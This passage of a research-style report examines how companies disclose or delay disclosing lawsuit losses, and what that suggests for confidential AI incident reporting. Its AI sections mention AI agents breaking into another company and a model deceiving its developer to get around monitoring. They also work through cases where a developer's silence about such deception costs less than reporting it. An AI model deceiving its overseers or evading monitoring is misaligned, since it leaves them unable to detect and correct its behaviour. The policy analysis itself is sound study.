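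Small suits can add up, too. Dollar General, a discount retailer, had 2,412 federal suits pending in 2006, while Target, a larger rival, had 83. Billings and colleagues found that companies with more total legal exposure had more volatile share prices and lower profits. According to the 2024 summary, the link with volatility held even for suits that companies never disclosed. Companies with many lawsuits may just be riskier businesses, so the suits may not be the cause. Still, the result weakens the assumption that suits too small to disclose individually don't matter to investors.

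The best evidence that companies do disclose serious suits comes from Chen, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *CEOs' Legal Expertise and Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies*. To compare chief executives with and without law degrees, they read companies' quarterly and annual reports by hand and followed each case from its first mention to its end. They found 850 material cases that began between 1993 and 2016, counting a case as material if the company's payout, net of insurance, exceeded 0.5 percent of its total assets. Companies had mentioned all but two of these cases before the cases ended.

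However, Chen and colleagues took their 850 cases from Audit Analytics, which gets them from SEC filings. If a company paid a material sum over a case that no filing ever mentioned, the case isn't in the sample. The sample can include companies that kept quiet until they announced a settlement, and it includes two. The researchers also left out cases that lasted a year or less, where sudden settlements might be most common. About two-fifths of the 850 cases concerned accounting, disclosure or securities law. Many of these are shareholder suits, which companies nearly always report.

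The federal docket covers every suit of a given type but rarely shows the cost, because most settlement amounts are private, while company filings often give the cost but only for suits that companies disclosed. The older finding of silence just before a case ended may be compatible with the newer one. If a company described a suit during the suit's first year and then dropped it from later reports, Chen and colleagues would count that suit as disclosed, but a study of the last report before the settlement would not.

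Outright silence about a very large federal lawsuit is probably rare. Silence about middling ones that end badly is probably not.

### Warnings that come late or never

When companies disclose a suit at all, they usually do it early. In the 2021 sample, 60 percent of disclosures came within 90 days of the filing, about the time it takes for the next quarterly report to come out. The 850 material cases lasted about 13 quarters on average, and the first disclosure came nearly two quarters in. Some of that delay is unavoidable, since a company sued in the middle of a quarter has to wait for that quarter's report.

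Within 90 days, companies had disclosed 45 percent of the suits they went on to lose, compared with 62 percent of those they went on to win. The lost group contains only 182 disclosures. Companies may have needed time to see that a case was serious, but managers putting off bad news would produce the same pattern.

A first disclosure tends to contain little beyond the basic facts. When employees sued the drug company Amgen in August 2007 over its retirement plans, the company's next quarterly report gave the date, the court and the allegations. Investors also need to know whether a suit could hurt the company. Chen and colleagues counted an early warning if the company stated that the case could have a material effect, estimated the loss or reported an accrual. Companies gave an early warning in 51 percent of the material cases.

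The test was lenient enough that the internet company Limelight Networks passed it in 2008 by writing that a defeat could seriously affect its ability to do business, without giving a figure. Other companies were more specific. Pizza Inn, a restaurant chain, wrote in 2005 that it could owe a claimant about $5.4 million plus interest and legal expenses, and Nuverra Environmental Solutions reported in 2013 that it had taken a charge of $16 million. In the other half of the cases, no report up to the settlement passed the test. Across all 850 cases, the median loss was $7 million, and the median loss relative to company size was 2.2 percent of total assets.

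When companies did warn, three-quarters of the warnings came in the first 14 percent of the case's life. Few companies seem to have first described a suit without a warning and then added one as the case got worse. ASC 450, by contrast, assumes that managers reassess the odds every quarter and change the disclosure when the odds change. Billings and colleagues similarly found from the court data in 2021 that the type of claim and the circumstances of its filing seemed to explain the decision to disclose better than anything that happened later in the case.

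A company that gave no warning did not necessarily violate ASC 450. It may have stated that it could not estimate the loss, which can satisfy the rule but does not count as a warning in this study. It may also have accrued the loss without disclosing the accrual, as in FASB's own model disclosure. The researchers also knew how each case had ended, whereas managers had to predict the outcome when deciding what to disclose.

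The data also give the companies some support, because the larger the eventual payout, the more likely the company was to have warned of it, other things being equal. Companies run by lawyers first disclosed a suit about 18 days sooner than other companies, but they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to give an early warning of a payout, and that gap came from the cases with larger settlements. *Lawyer CEOs and Strategic Disclosure of Litigation Loss Contingencies* (2026), the published version of the study, reports both results for lawyer-run companies and attributes the missing warnings to fear of helping the plaintiffs.

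### Disclosures without a figure

Hennes (2014), in *Disclosure of contingent legal liabilities*, examined how companies described employment discrimination suits. The companies gave little numerical detail about the losses they expected, but their wording was more useful. When a company said it could not estimate the loss, or that it was willing to consider a settlement, a loss was more likely and tended to be larger. When it mentioned an accrual or warned that the case might be material, a more than trivial loss was more likely.

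In the cases Hennes studied, a statement that a loss "cannot be estimated" was a bad sign, although it sounds neutral. This may be because a company has no reason to discuss estimating a loss it considers remote. The settlement signal is less surprising, given how accountants treat settlement offers. But investors can use such signals only after learning from many past cases what the phrases tend to mean, and only if the company has disclosed the suit. Discrimination suits are among those companies disclose least.

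DeVides and Hwang (2024), in *Does litigation contingency disclosure in corporate filings matter?*, ran a related test on settled securities class actions, sorting each company's disclosures before the settlement into optimistic and pessimistic. Companies with optimistic disclosures settled for less than those with pessimistic ones. Investors generally reacted badly to news that a case was over, but less badly if the company's disclosures had been pessimistic.

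So in these cases the tone was informative, though the reason is unclear. Managers may have judged their cases well. A gloomy note may also have encouraged the plaintiffs to hold out for more, and so helped cause the loss it warned of. The sample leaves out suits that courts dismissed, where optimism would have been most justified.

Chen and colleagues studied a wider range of suits and got a less flattering result on optimism. They looked at claims that a case had no merit or was unlikely to have a material effect. At companies whose chief executive was not a lawyer, 73 percent of the cases behind these claims ended in an immaterial loss, about the same as the 74 percent (2,367 of 3,217) in the whole sample. An investor who ignored the claims and assumed that every case was minor would have done about as well. At companies run by lawyers the figure was 81 percent, a little above the overall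 rate, but the published version reports no link between lawyer CEOs and optimistic claims in cases with immaterial losses.

DeVides and Hwang compared settlement amounts within one type of suit, while Chen and colleagues only tested whether a loss exceeded a threshold. A disclosure's wording may well help an investor rank similar suits, but it won't tell them whether to expect a loss of $5 million or $50 million.

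### What could play the part of the docket for AI incidents?

Billings and colleagues could count undisclosed suits because a court clerk opens a file on every suit, whether or not the defendant mentions it. They cite two earlier studies that used government data in the same way. Barth, McNichols and Wilson (1997) used data from the Environmental Protection Agency to examine how 257 companies disclosed environmental liabilities. Gleason and Mills (2002) used data from the US tax authority and found inadequate disclosure of tax contingencies at 100 large industrial companies.

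Even the federal docket is incomplete. The 2021 study left out state and foreign courts, and it could not cover arbitration, which is how Starbucks came to owe Kraft $2.8 billion. But within its limits, a docket is a nearly ideal outside record. Someone other than the company creates it, it includes minor cases as well as major ones, and each entry has a date and names the defendant. No source on AI incidents has all these features.

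Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, include names and dates and can be searched by anyone, but they rely mainly on news reports and public submissions. Because an incident is added only after someone has publicised it, these databases share the weakness of Audit Analytics. If a developer keeps quiet about an incident and nobody else notices, it will be missing both from the developer's reports and from the database a researcher would use to check them.

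Companies that AI agents have broken into are the closest equivalent to plaintiffs. They have their own logs, and their interests differ from the developer's. But a plaintiff has to name a defendant, and a breached company may not know whose agent broke in. Hugging Face didn't know until OpenAI came forward. Some victims won't notice the breach, or will prefer to say nothing. Most importantly, some incidents have no outside victim. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, only the developer has the evidence. California can require developers to report such deception even if no one has been hurt yet.

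Outside researchers can see such evidence if the developer lets them in, but they work on terms the developer has agreed to. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined less than three weeks of activity when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. An investigation like this gives much more detail than a docket entry, but it starts from a known event, so it does little to reveal how many others there were. Researchers without access can test released models and publish what they find, but they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally.

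Government evaluators test models, sometimes before release, and their results can show whether a developer's own risk assessment is believable. But the tests show only what a model can do under the evaluators' conditions, not what it has done elsewhere. Unless evaluators also have access to the developer's logs, they will learn of an incident during internal use only if the developer tells them.

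One might try to combine these partial sources the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by netting twice and marking the first catch. If the second net catches few marked fish, there must be many fish that neither net caught. With two lists, the estimated total is the product of their lengths divided by the number of entries they share.

This formula can be tested on the lawsuit data because the docket gives the true total. In the 2021 sample, defendants disclosed 2,709 suits. Other parties, such as plaintiffs and co-defendants, disclosed 3,789, and 695 were on both lists. The formula gives 2,709 × 3,789 ÷ 695, or about 14,800 suits. The docket had 90,255, so the estimate misses about five-sixths of them. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent and that every suit has the same chance of getting onto them. But a suit important enough for one party to mention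 is more likely to be mentioned by another, and tens of thousands were too minor for anyone to disclose.

Two lists of publicised AI incidents would probably be biased in the same direction. Worse, the incidents missing from both could include serious ones that happened out of public view.

California may be better placed than any outside researcher to do something like the docket study. Cal OES receives reports from both developers and the public, so when an outsider reported an incident, officials could check whether the developer had also reported it, and how many days earlier or later. The annual summary could then give the totals without naming companies. The comparison would still miss incidents that outsiders cannot see.

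Officials would need to sort the reports by severity before drawing conclusions from the result. Most reports from the public will probably concern events far below the legal threshold, so a low match rate would otherwise prove as little as the 2.7 percent figure does for lawsuits. Chen and colleagues could judge the severity of lawsuits by what each company paid. For most AI incidents there is no payment to look at, and the developer holds most of the facts that would show how serious the incident was.

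## Why managers wait

Companies gave no early warning of about half the material losses that Chen and colleagues studied. Some managers probably did not see the loss coming, but others may have seen it and concluded that waiting was cheaper.

### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

An example with invented numbers shows how waiting can save a company money. A company expects to settle a lawsuit for about $100 million, and its managers are deciding whether to tell investors that figure now. The plaintiff's lawyers would see it too, which the managers think would raise the settlement by $6 million on average. The company is also about to sell $400 million of ten-year bonds. If the disclosure raised the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would pay an extra $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years. Disclosing the figure now would therefore cost the company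 $10 million in total.

Staying silent about a likely loss costs the company money only if its managers are caught. The settlement will probably become public anyway, so catching them means showing that they had already judged the loss likely enough to disclose. Suppose being caught would cost the company a $30 million penalty and $50 million in lost reputation, while disclosing now would cost $10 million. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, silence costs $8 million on average, which is $2 million less than disclosing. If the chance is 15 percent, silence costs $12 million, and disclosing is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 12.5 percent, so a small change in the chance of being caught can change the managers' decision even if the lawsuit stays the same.

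| Expected settlement | Chance of detection | Cost of speaking now | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $8 million | Silence |
| $100 million | 15% | $10 million | $12 million | Speaking |
| $1.5 billion | 15% | $94 million | $12 million | Silence |
| $1.5 billion | 100% | $94 million | $80 million | Silence |

In the last two rows, a warning raises the settlement by the same 6 percent, but the settlement is 15 times larger. At that size, a warning costs more than the entire penalty for staying silent, so silence is cheaper even if detection is certain. A penalty that doesn't grow with the loss is therefore least effective in the largest cases.

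The illustration leaves out several reasons why managers disclose or wait. ASC 450 requires the disclosure regardless of the consequences, and many managers comply for that reason alone. Others don't disclose because they are too optimistic. Waiting is also attractive because the problem may go away. About three-quarters of the cases in Chen and colleagues' data ended in an immaterial loss, and a manager who waits and then wins never has to explain why they didn't disclose.

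The managers who decide whether to disclose a potential loss also rarely pay for it themselves. *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2023) cites evidence that individual officers and directors contributed nothing in 98 percent of US securities class actions settled between 2006 and 2012. Managers more often risk damage to their careers.

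Schantl and Wagenhofer model this formally for bad news. An owner who may hold private information about a firm sells it to investors. If the owner says nothing, investors can't tell whether there is bad news or no news, so they offer a little less. If bad news comes out later, they can hire a lawyer to sue over the owner's silence. The lawyer covers the cost of the case in return for a share of the proceeds, so sues only when the losses are large. If the court finds that the owner withheld information, insurance compensates the investors and the owner suffers a private penalty.

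When that penalty is moderate, the owner's best policy changes direction three times as the news gets worse:

- The owner discloses good news and mildly bad news, because silence would bring a lower price.
- Middling bad news stays hidden, because no lawyer would find it worth suing over.
- Very bad news comes out, because the penalty would outweigh the gain from hiding it.
- The owner hides extremely bad news, because selling at an inflated price is worth more than the penalty costs.

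The right to sue has a second effect in the model. Investors who expect compensation if something goes wrong will pay more for a silent firm, which makes silence more attractive to an owner with mildly bad news. A greater risk of lawsuits therefore leads owners to disclose more very bad news and less mildly bad news. Schantl and Wagenhofer offer this as a reason some empirical studies find that the threat of litigation increases disclosure and others that it reduces it.

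The model describes voluntary disclosure by someone selling a whole firm, so it doesn't fully apply to a footnote under ASC 450. But the seller in the model withholds the worst news, which is worrying for any reporting system because that news is the most important to report.

### What companies gain by holding back

Waiting can help a company meet a profit forecast. Huang, Lohwasser and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Opportunistic Avoidance of Litigation Loss Accruals and the Mitigating Effects of Auditors*. Companies whose preliminary earnings would just meet analysts' forecasts were more likely to disclose a possible litigation loss without accruing it, on the grounds that it did not meet the conditions for an accrual.

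If a company with 100 million shares is on course to earn exactly the $1.00 a share that analysts expect, accruing $2 million before tax for a lawsuit lowers earnings by two cents a share, and the company misses the forecast. Disclosing the lawsuit only in a note leaves earnings unchanged. Managers can choose the note by judging the loss "reasonably possible" instead of "probable", and outsiders can rarely show that they were wrong. Using preliminary earnings also avoids a problem, because final earnings already include the result of that decision.

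Investors in these companies still learned that the lawsuit existed, but not that the company thought it would probably pay. Huang and colleagues found that the effect was weaker where the auditor knew the industry or had experience with litigation losses.

The effect of debt is harder to predict, because it could push a company toward disclosure or away from it. A heavily indebted company has reason to hide a lawsuit, since lenders who hear of it may see a greater risk of bankruptcy and charge more. But lenders also watch such companies more closely. Borrowers often have to disclose material lawsuits when they take out a loan, and some loan agreements require them to report new ones.

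Billings and colleagues tested this in their 2021 draft on the federal court data. Companies with more debt relative to their size were less likely to disclose a given suit, after controlling for company size, profitability, the length of the case, the number of suits the company faced, the type of plaintiff and press coverage. The link was strongest in suits the companies went on to lose and was not significant in suits they won.

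We would expect this pattern if some indebted companies were hiding their worst cases. If indebted companies merely attracted more trivial suits, debt should not matter most in the cases that ended badly. But companies disclosed only 182 of the suits they lost, so the strongest result depends on few disclosures. In the separate sample of personal injury suits, the few companies that disclosed had more debt, not less. The abstract of the 2026 article lists materiality, enforcement and the information investors already have among the factors associated with disclosure, but does not single out debt.

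In the same data, companies were more likely to disclose a suit when the press had covered it or another party to the case had disclosed it. A company gains little by staying silent if someone else is going to reveal the suit. Billings and colleagues also think that companies want to shape the story. Consistent with this, the defendant disclosed first in about half of the 695 suits that both it and another party disclosed. Disclosures by others mattered less in suits that companies lost, where a company has less of a story to tell.

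A company may also keep quiet about a lawsuit to avoid alarming its customers. ASC 450 exists to inform investors, but customers can read the same public filings. A large lawsuit against a supplier puts its customers at risk as well, because the supplier may run short of money or lose the right to make a product. If one customer accounts for 40 percent of its sales, a worrying note in the accounts could cost the supplier far more than the lawsuit. In *Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies When Customer-Supplier Relationships Are at Risk*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that suppliers that depend on a few principal customers withheld more information than suppliers that do not.

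### How lenders respond to a warning

These incentives make sense only if outsiders punish disclosure. Lou (2019), in *Disclosure of pending lawsuits and bond terms*, tested this on 838 bonds sold by 219 companies that were facing lawsuits at the time. Lou used a text search to find which lawsuits each company had mentioned in its quarterly and annual reports.

Companies that disclosed more of their lawsuits paid more to borrow. When the share of lawsuits disclosed was one standard deviation higher, the yield spread (the extra interest a company pays over a safe bond) was about ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, higher. The bond costs in the illustration are based on this difference, which is about 5 percent of the average spread. The effect was larger for companies with poor credit or few analysts following them, because investors had less other information about them. Companies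 that disclosed more were also more likely to have bond contracts that treated an unpaid court judgment above a certain size as a default.

Among companies that disclosed, however, those that gave more detail paid lower yields. Lou scored their notes for detail, giving points for information on how the case had developed and what it might cost. Lou's explanation is that investors take the decision to disclose as a sign that a material loss is reasonably possible, and take detail as a sign that the company is not hiding something worse.

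Lou also found that companies wrote less about lawsuits that ended in larger losses. The candid companies tended to have milder cases, so their lower yields may reflect good news in the details rather than a reward for candour. A company with a terrible case would have had bad news to disclose, so a long, candid note might not have lowered its yields.

Another problem is that Lou treats Audit Analytics as covering all federal lawsuits against public companies. If the database's cases come from SEC filings, as Billings and colleagues describe, most of Lou's "silent" companies had lawsuits that another party had made public. Bond investors could have already known about many of those suits, which makes it less clear what they were reacting to.

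### When the chief executive is a lawyer

A company that gives no warning of a loss may be hiding it or may not have known it was coming. Comparing chief executives trained in law with other chief executives is one way to tell these explanations apart. Those with legal training should understand a lawsuit better and sooner, so if ignorance were the main reason for silence, they should warn investors more often.

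Chen and colleagues tested this on their 850 material cases. They counted any chief executive with a law degree as a lawyer. Lawyers ran the company in 9 percent of the cases, or about 75. The figures below come from the 2021 draft of *Lawyer CEOs and Strategic Disclosure of Litigation Loss Contingencies*.

The researchers measured how long each company took to mention the case, as a share of the case's total length. They compared companies with and without a lawyer in charge, allowing for the size of the eventual payout, the company's size, debt and past lawsuits, the chief executive's age and pay, press coverage, and the type of case. Companies run by lawyers mentioned the case sooner, which is the 18-day difference described above. That difference came from the 564 cases in which legal training should help most. In the other 286, which concerned accounting or patents and called for other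 expertise, the two groups did not differ significantly.

In the second test, companies run by lawyers were 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to give early warnings. The gap appeared only in the half of cases with larger payouts relative to company assets.

Among companies that gave an early warning, those run by lawyers gave it sooner, by nearly 4 percent of the case's length, or about six weeks in a typical case. The lawyers were also quick to mention a case, but they more often gave no warning of the most expensive losses.

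Chen and colleagues attribute this to how much each kind of disclosure reveals. The first mention of a lawsuit repeats facts already on the public docket, so the plaintiff learns nothing new. A warning reveals what the company fears, which is worth more to the plaintiff when more money is at stake. In terms of the illustration, the first mention costs the company almost nothing, so even a small chance of detection is enough to make managers disclose the lawsuit. A warning is expensive, and managers who know how plaintiffs' lawyers think may be the most aware of that.

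On this reading, managers delay more because of what a disclosure would reveal than because they don't know the likely loss. The study is the best evidence on this point in this research, but lawyers may instead know how unpredictable verdicts are and so be more willing to say that they cannot estimate a loss, which the study does not count as a warning. That caution would also be most common in large, complicated cases.

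Legal knowledge alone does not seem to cause silence. Companies whose general counsel, the head of the in-house legal team, was among the five best-paid executives were more likely to give early warnings, particularly of large losses. Chen and colleagues see the general counsel as a gatekeeper. A chief executive has to answer for the settlement and the share price as well as for compliance, which may be why chief executives with legal training tend to do the opposite.

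The results held when companies were matched on litigation risk and past lawsuits, and when the sample excluded companies that had hired a top-ten law firm for their defence. Having a lawyer in charge made no difference in immaterial cases, where there should be nothing to hide.

Another check is less reassuring. Companies expecting trouble may hire lawyers as chief executives, so Chen and colleagues predicted which companies would have one, partly from how common lawyer chief executives were at other companies in the same area. The effects were in the same direction as in the main test, but the sample fell to 349 cases or fewer, and the estimated effect on the timing of the first mention was about 75 times larger. Taken literally, that estimate means that raising the chance of having a lawyer as chief executive from zero to 100% would bring the first mention forward by more than the length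 of the case.

The main result is also fairly fragile. An 8.5-point gap across about 75 cases amounts to six or seven missing warnings. Before adjustment for other differences between companies, having a lawyer in charge was not significantly correlated with either the timing of the first mention or the chance of a warning. The adjustments are reasonable, but the finding depends on them.

### What the correlations cannot prove

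None of these studies could assign chief executives, debts or customers to companies at random, so none can entirely rule out other explanations, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about their own. For example, *Making the Case for Lawyer CEOs*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that companies run by lawyers perform better only in industries with a lot of litigation or fast growth. If so, companies in those industries have good reason to appoint lawyers, and their lawsuits may differ from other companies' in ways that no database records.

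Another problem is that Chen and colleagues set their materiality threshold on the payout, which they know only once the case is over. If managers are right that a warning raises the settlement, some cases will cross the threshold because the company warned, and others will stay below it because the company kept quiet. The cases kept below it will count as immaterial, so nobody will check them for a missing warning. This would also help explain why companies were more likely to have warned of larger payouts.

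The main limitation of these studies is that they infer managers' reasons from what companies did. An indebted company that leaves out a lawsuit may be hiding it from its lenders, or its legal department may be small and overworked. The data include no explanations from the managers themselves. The safer conclusion, which Billings and colleagues drew on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2024, is that managers consider many things beyond those in the accounting rules.

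Better evidence comes from changes that companies did not choose. In 2010, in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, the US Supreme Court ruled that shareholders who had bought their shares on foreign exchanges could not sue in US courts. According to a study described by the American Accounting Association, companies with more of their shares trading abroad, which the ruling had made safer from lawsuits, then cut back more on publishing earnings forecasts. This supports the idea that companies disclose less when the threat of lawsuits weakens. But these forecasts were voluntary, and a company may treat a required note about a lawsuit differently.

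### The choice facing an AI developer

A developer that discovers an incident can make the same comparison, but it has more to lose from the first mention. A company reveals little by first mentioning a lawsuit, because the docket is public. When a developer first mentions an incident inside its own systems, it reveals that the incident happened, which was secret. The first mention is therefore the step a developer has most reason to delay, though companies facing a lawsuit usually take it within two quarters.

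No comparable data exist on AI developers' decisions, because the reporting laws are new and the reports are confidential. The studies of lawsuit disclosure can only suggest which pressures to expect.

Fundraising is the most obvious reason for an AI developer to delay reporting an incident. A developer selling $10 billion of new shares would raise $100 million less if news of the incident lowered the price by 1 percent, which is a strong reason to wait until the sale closes. A company about to sell bonds has a similar reason to keep a lawsuit quiet. A developer listed on a stock exchange would also face pressure to meet analysts' forecasts every quarter.

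But a stock market listing also makes silence riskier, because anyone who buys the shares could sue. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, more than twice the number in 2023. A privately held developer has far fewer shareholders who could sue, so it may be under less pressure to disclose.

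The state laws keep reports confidential, which changes this calculation. A report that only a state office reads should not move a share price, so filing one should hurt the developer less than announcing the incident. Confidentiality does less to ease the fear of new regulation, because the state still receives the reports. California's annual summaries will go to the legislature, so a developer that reports frankly may be helping to make the case for stricter rules. Those rules would also bind its competitors, which would make them less damaging, but each developer would still prefer that the evidence came from someone else.

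Managers fear that one report will become evidence in another proceeding, and this happened to Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required it to report what had happened, but the public learned the full account only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued. In March 2025, according to Pao and colleagues, a federal court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found them different enough to let key claims proceed, including the allegation that the company had knowingly or recklessly misled investors.

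A developer's lawyers could conclude from this that the report did the damage because the public account left out the worst part. That fits the facts better than the other lesson they could take, which is to put as little as possible in the report. A developer that gives its investors the same account it gives the state has much less to fear. On that view, a mandatory confidential report makes later public silence riskier, because it proves what the company knew and when.

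Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to keep their statements consistent and to use plain, non-technical language in public, because courts can test technical terms against a standard definition. In the Cruise case, the court let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering term, but not over "fully driverless". The advice is sound for the client, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague in public statements, as many companies already are in their notes on lawsuits.

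Others argue that reporting makes a developer safer in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, reasons that a company being sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and that it has the documents to do so if it reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies that reporting could open the way to lawsuits.

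Both can be right, depending on what the developer did after reporting. A record of incidents is a good defence if the developer fixed the problems, but if it did nothing, the record is strong evidence against it, since it shows that the developer knew. Jeanmarie's argument therefore gives careful developers a reason to report and careless ones a reason not to. Neither side offers data on how courts have treated such records.

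Some developers may improve their reputations by publishing their own incidents, as Anthropic and Meta have done. A developer that sells its products partly on trust can present these disclosures as proof that it looks for problems and admits them. Disclosure may also help the whole sector. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible one.

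The lawsuit research suggests that voluntary disclosure may leave out the worst news. In Schantl and Wagenhofer's model, owners volunteer mildly bad news because silence would make investors suspect worse, and in Lou's data the companies that gave the most detail had the milder cases. An AI developer may likewise publish the incidents that make it look vigilant, in which case readers would learn little about the ones it has not published.

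The chance of detection probably matters more than any of these motives, and it varies widely between AI incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million, net of any gain in reputation, and that being exposed after staying silent would cost $200 million. If the developer's AI agents have broken into another company, whose logs may reveal the attack, the chance of detection might be 50 percent. Silence would then cost $100 million on average, so reporting is cheaper. If a model has deceived its developer during internal use and only a few employees know, the chance might be 1 percent, and silence would cost $2 million on average. Raising the cost of exposure alone would make reporting cheaper in that case only if the cost exceeded $3 billion.

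## What auditors can and cannot correct

Auditors check a company's accounts at least once a year and see papers that investors never see, including its legal bills. This should make it riskier for a manager to keep quiet about a likely loss. Yet the companies in the 850 material cases described earlier had auditors and still gave no early warning in about half of those cases. One reason is that an auditor cannot judge a lawsuit alone, and the company's lawyers, who could help most, have followed a policy of saying very little since 1975.

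### From management's list to the lawyers' reply

PCAOB's *AS 2505* sets out how auditors of US listed companies check lawsuits. The auditor has to gather evidence on whether a possible loss exists, when its cause arose, how likely the company is to lose and how much it could pay. Managers are the main source for all of this, because they know the facts first and often control what the company does next. The work usually runs as follows:

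1. The managers list the company's lawsuits and threatened claims and give their view of each. They normally also assure the auditor in writing that they have disclosed everything the accounting standard requires. (The SEC has charged officers with lying to auditors, so the assurance has some force.)
2. The auditor looks for cases missing from the list by reading lawyers' letters and invoices, board minutes, loan agreements and correspondence with tax offices and other agencies.
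3. At the auditor's request, the managers send a letter of inquiry to the lawyers who handle the cases. They ask the lawyers to give the odds and the likely cost, or to say where they disagree with the managers' view, and to name any case the list leaves out.
4. The lawyers reply to the auditor.

Auditors rarely have legal training, so the lawyers' reply is their main way of confirming what the managers have told them. A large invoice for a case that isn't on the list should prompt questions, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the company will lose.

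The procedure is weaker for claims that nobody has made yet. The managers alone decide which of these go on the list, and the lawyers comment only on those. A lawyer who knows of another claim that the company may have to disclose tells the client but not the auditor. The auditor relies on the lawyer's general confirmation that they would advise the client about such claims. If the client ignores the advice, the lawyer may have to resign, so AS 2505 tells auditors to consider asking why a lawyer has left. In some cases the resignation may be the auditor's only sign of an undisclosed claim.

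When a lawyer's reply says little, the auditor can ask for a meeting, where the lawyer may explain an unsettled point of law more fully than in a letter. The company's in-house lawyers can sometimes provide the confirmation, but their word cannot replace information that outside lawyers refuse to give. An outright refusal limits the scope of the audit, so the auditor cannot give an unqualified ("clean") opinion. This is a serious threat because SEC policy, as quoted in the bar's guidance, is to reject opinions qualified on these grounds in filings for a public offering.

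A lawyer who replies that the outcome is too uncertain to predict has not refused to answer. The auditor will ordinarily accept that nobody can reasonably estimate the result, and then consider whether the audit report needs to mention it. A cautious lawyer will therefore nearly always give this reply rather than refuse, and the auditor has little means of telling whether the outcome really is too uncertain to predict.

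### The treaty

The lawyers' caution has a formal basis in an agreement that lawyers and accountants call "the treaty". After FASB issued SFAS 5, auditors needed to know what lawyers thought of their clients' cases, and lawyers were reluctant to tell them. According to *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (Wilson, Keller and colleagues, 2020), the American Bar Association (ABA) and the accounting profession worked out a compromise, with some prompting from the SEC. The ABA approved its half, a statement of policy for lawyers, in December 1975, and the accountants' institute issued the matching audit standard in January 1976.

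It exists mainly to protect privilege, a client's right to keep confidential exchanges with its lawyer out of court. A company that lets its lawyer share a frank assessment with the auditor may lose that right for the assessment, and perhaps for everything else the company and its lawyer have said on the subject. The plaintiff could then obtain the assessment and present it to a jury as an admission. The ABA also argued that managers would stop seeking early advice if they expected their lawyers to pass it on.

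Under the treaty, lawyers should identify the lawsuits they are handling but normally give no view of the outcome, except in the "relatively few clear cases" where a loss is either probable or remote. The ABA defined a loss as "probable" only if the company has just a slight chance of defending itself successfully and it is "extremely doubtful" that the claimant will fail. A lawyer should put a figure on the loss only if there is just a slight chance that the figure is inaccurate. The ABA added that nobody should infer from a lawyer's silence that the client will lose.

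The lawyers' definition of "probable" is therefore much stricter than the company's. If "slight" means 10 percent, the figure accountants use for "remote", the lawyers may offer a view only when the chance of losing is below 10 percent or above 90. In the first section's example, the company's chance of losing is 30, 60 and then 75 percent in quarters 2, 3 and 4, so the lawyers' letter could be the same all three times.

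Suppose that in the fourth quarter the lawyers privately put the chance of loss at 75 percent, but the managers tell the auditor it is 65. Under Deloitte's reading of ASC 450, the loss is probable at 75 percent but not at 65, so the lower figure lets the company avoid accruing $50 million, the bottom of its range. The managers invite the lawyers in their letter to say if they disagree, but the treaty lets the lawyers decline to give odds. If they decline, the auditor has nothing from them that contradicts the managers' estimate.

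Government investigations fit the treaty badly. Guidance that an ABA committee published in 1976 says that an investigation without charges is not threatened litigation, and records doubt about whether a lawyer may even describe one to the auditor unless the client asks. Courts have since required companies to disclose more. In a 2016 case about a kickback scheme on a New York City contract, a federal appeals court held that a company must disclose a potential claim if the claimant has shown that it is aware of the claim and it is reasonably possible, even if not probable, that the claimant will bring it. Wilson and colleagues advise lawyers to take such rulings into account. But the treaty's test is whether the claimant has shown a "present intention" to claim, so a company may have to disclose a claim that its lawyers need not mention to the auditor.

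Wilson and colleagues conclude that the treaty has served both professions well and has needed no substantive amendment. They sit, or have sat, on the ABA committee responsible for it, so their conclusion comes from one of the parties. They offer no evidence on how often auditors missed a loss that the lawyers could have warned them about. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the lawyers' assessments are privileged.

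The lawyers' fear is reasonable, though. In *Litigation Contingency Reporting* (Young and Carnall, 2011), the transcript of a New York City Bar event, the defence lawyer Michael Young says that many courts treat telling the auditor as giving up attorney-client privilege. Many of those courts still protect "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for a case, but a cautious lawyer would want more protection than that. Young's preferred solution was a law to keep whatever a company tells its auditor confidential.

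### The SEC's objection

Wayne Carnall was chief accountant of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings. According to an article in the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law, in 2010 he complained in speeches and writings about how little companies disclosed about litigation, and had staff write to companies whose reports seemed inadequate.

At the bar event in January 2011, Young asked about a company that omits a disclosure required by accounting rules after a lawyer cites the treaty and refuses to discuss the case with the auditor. If the SEC asked why, would the treaty be a defence? Carnall, speaking for himself and not for the SEC, said no. The treaty was an agreement between two private organisations, it had never been through the public process for setting accounting standards, and it was not part of US accounting rules. The company had to comply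 with those rules whatever its lawyers had agreed, and the auditor had to audit the result.

In Journal of Accountancy's *Handling of Litigation Contingency Disclosure Facing Greater SEC Scrutiny* (2011), Young later explained that the treaty was still in effect and still guided most conversations between auditors and lawyers, but that accounting principles took precedence.

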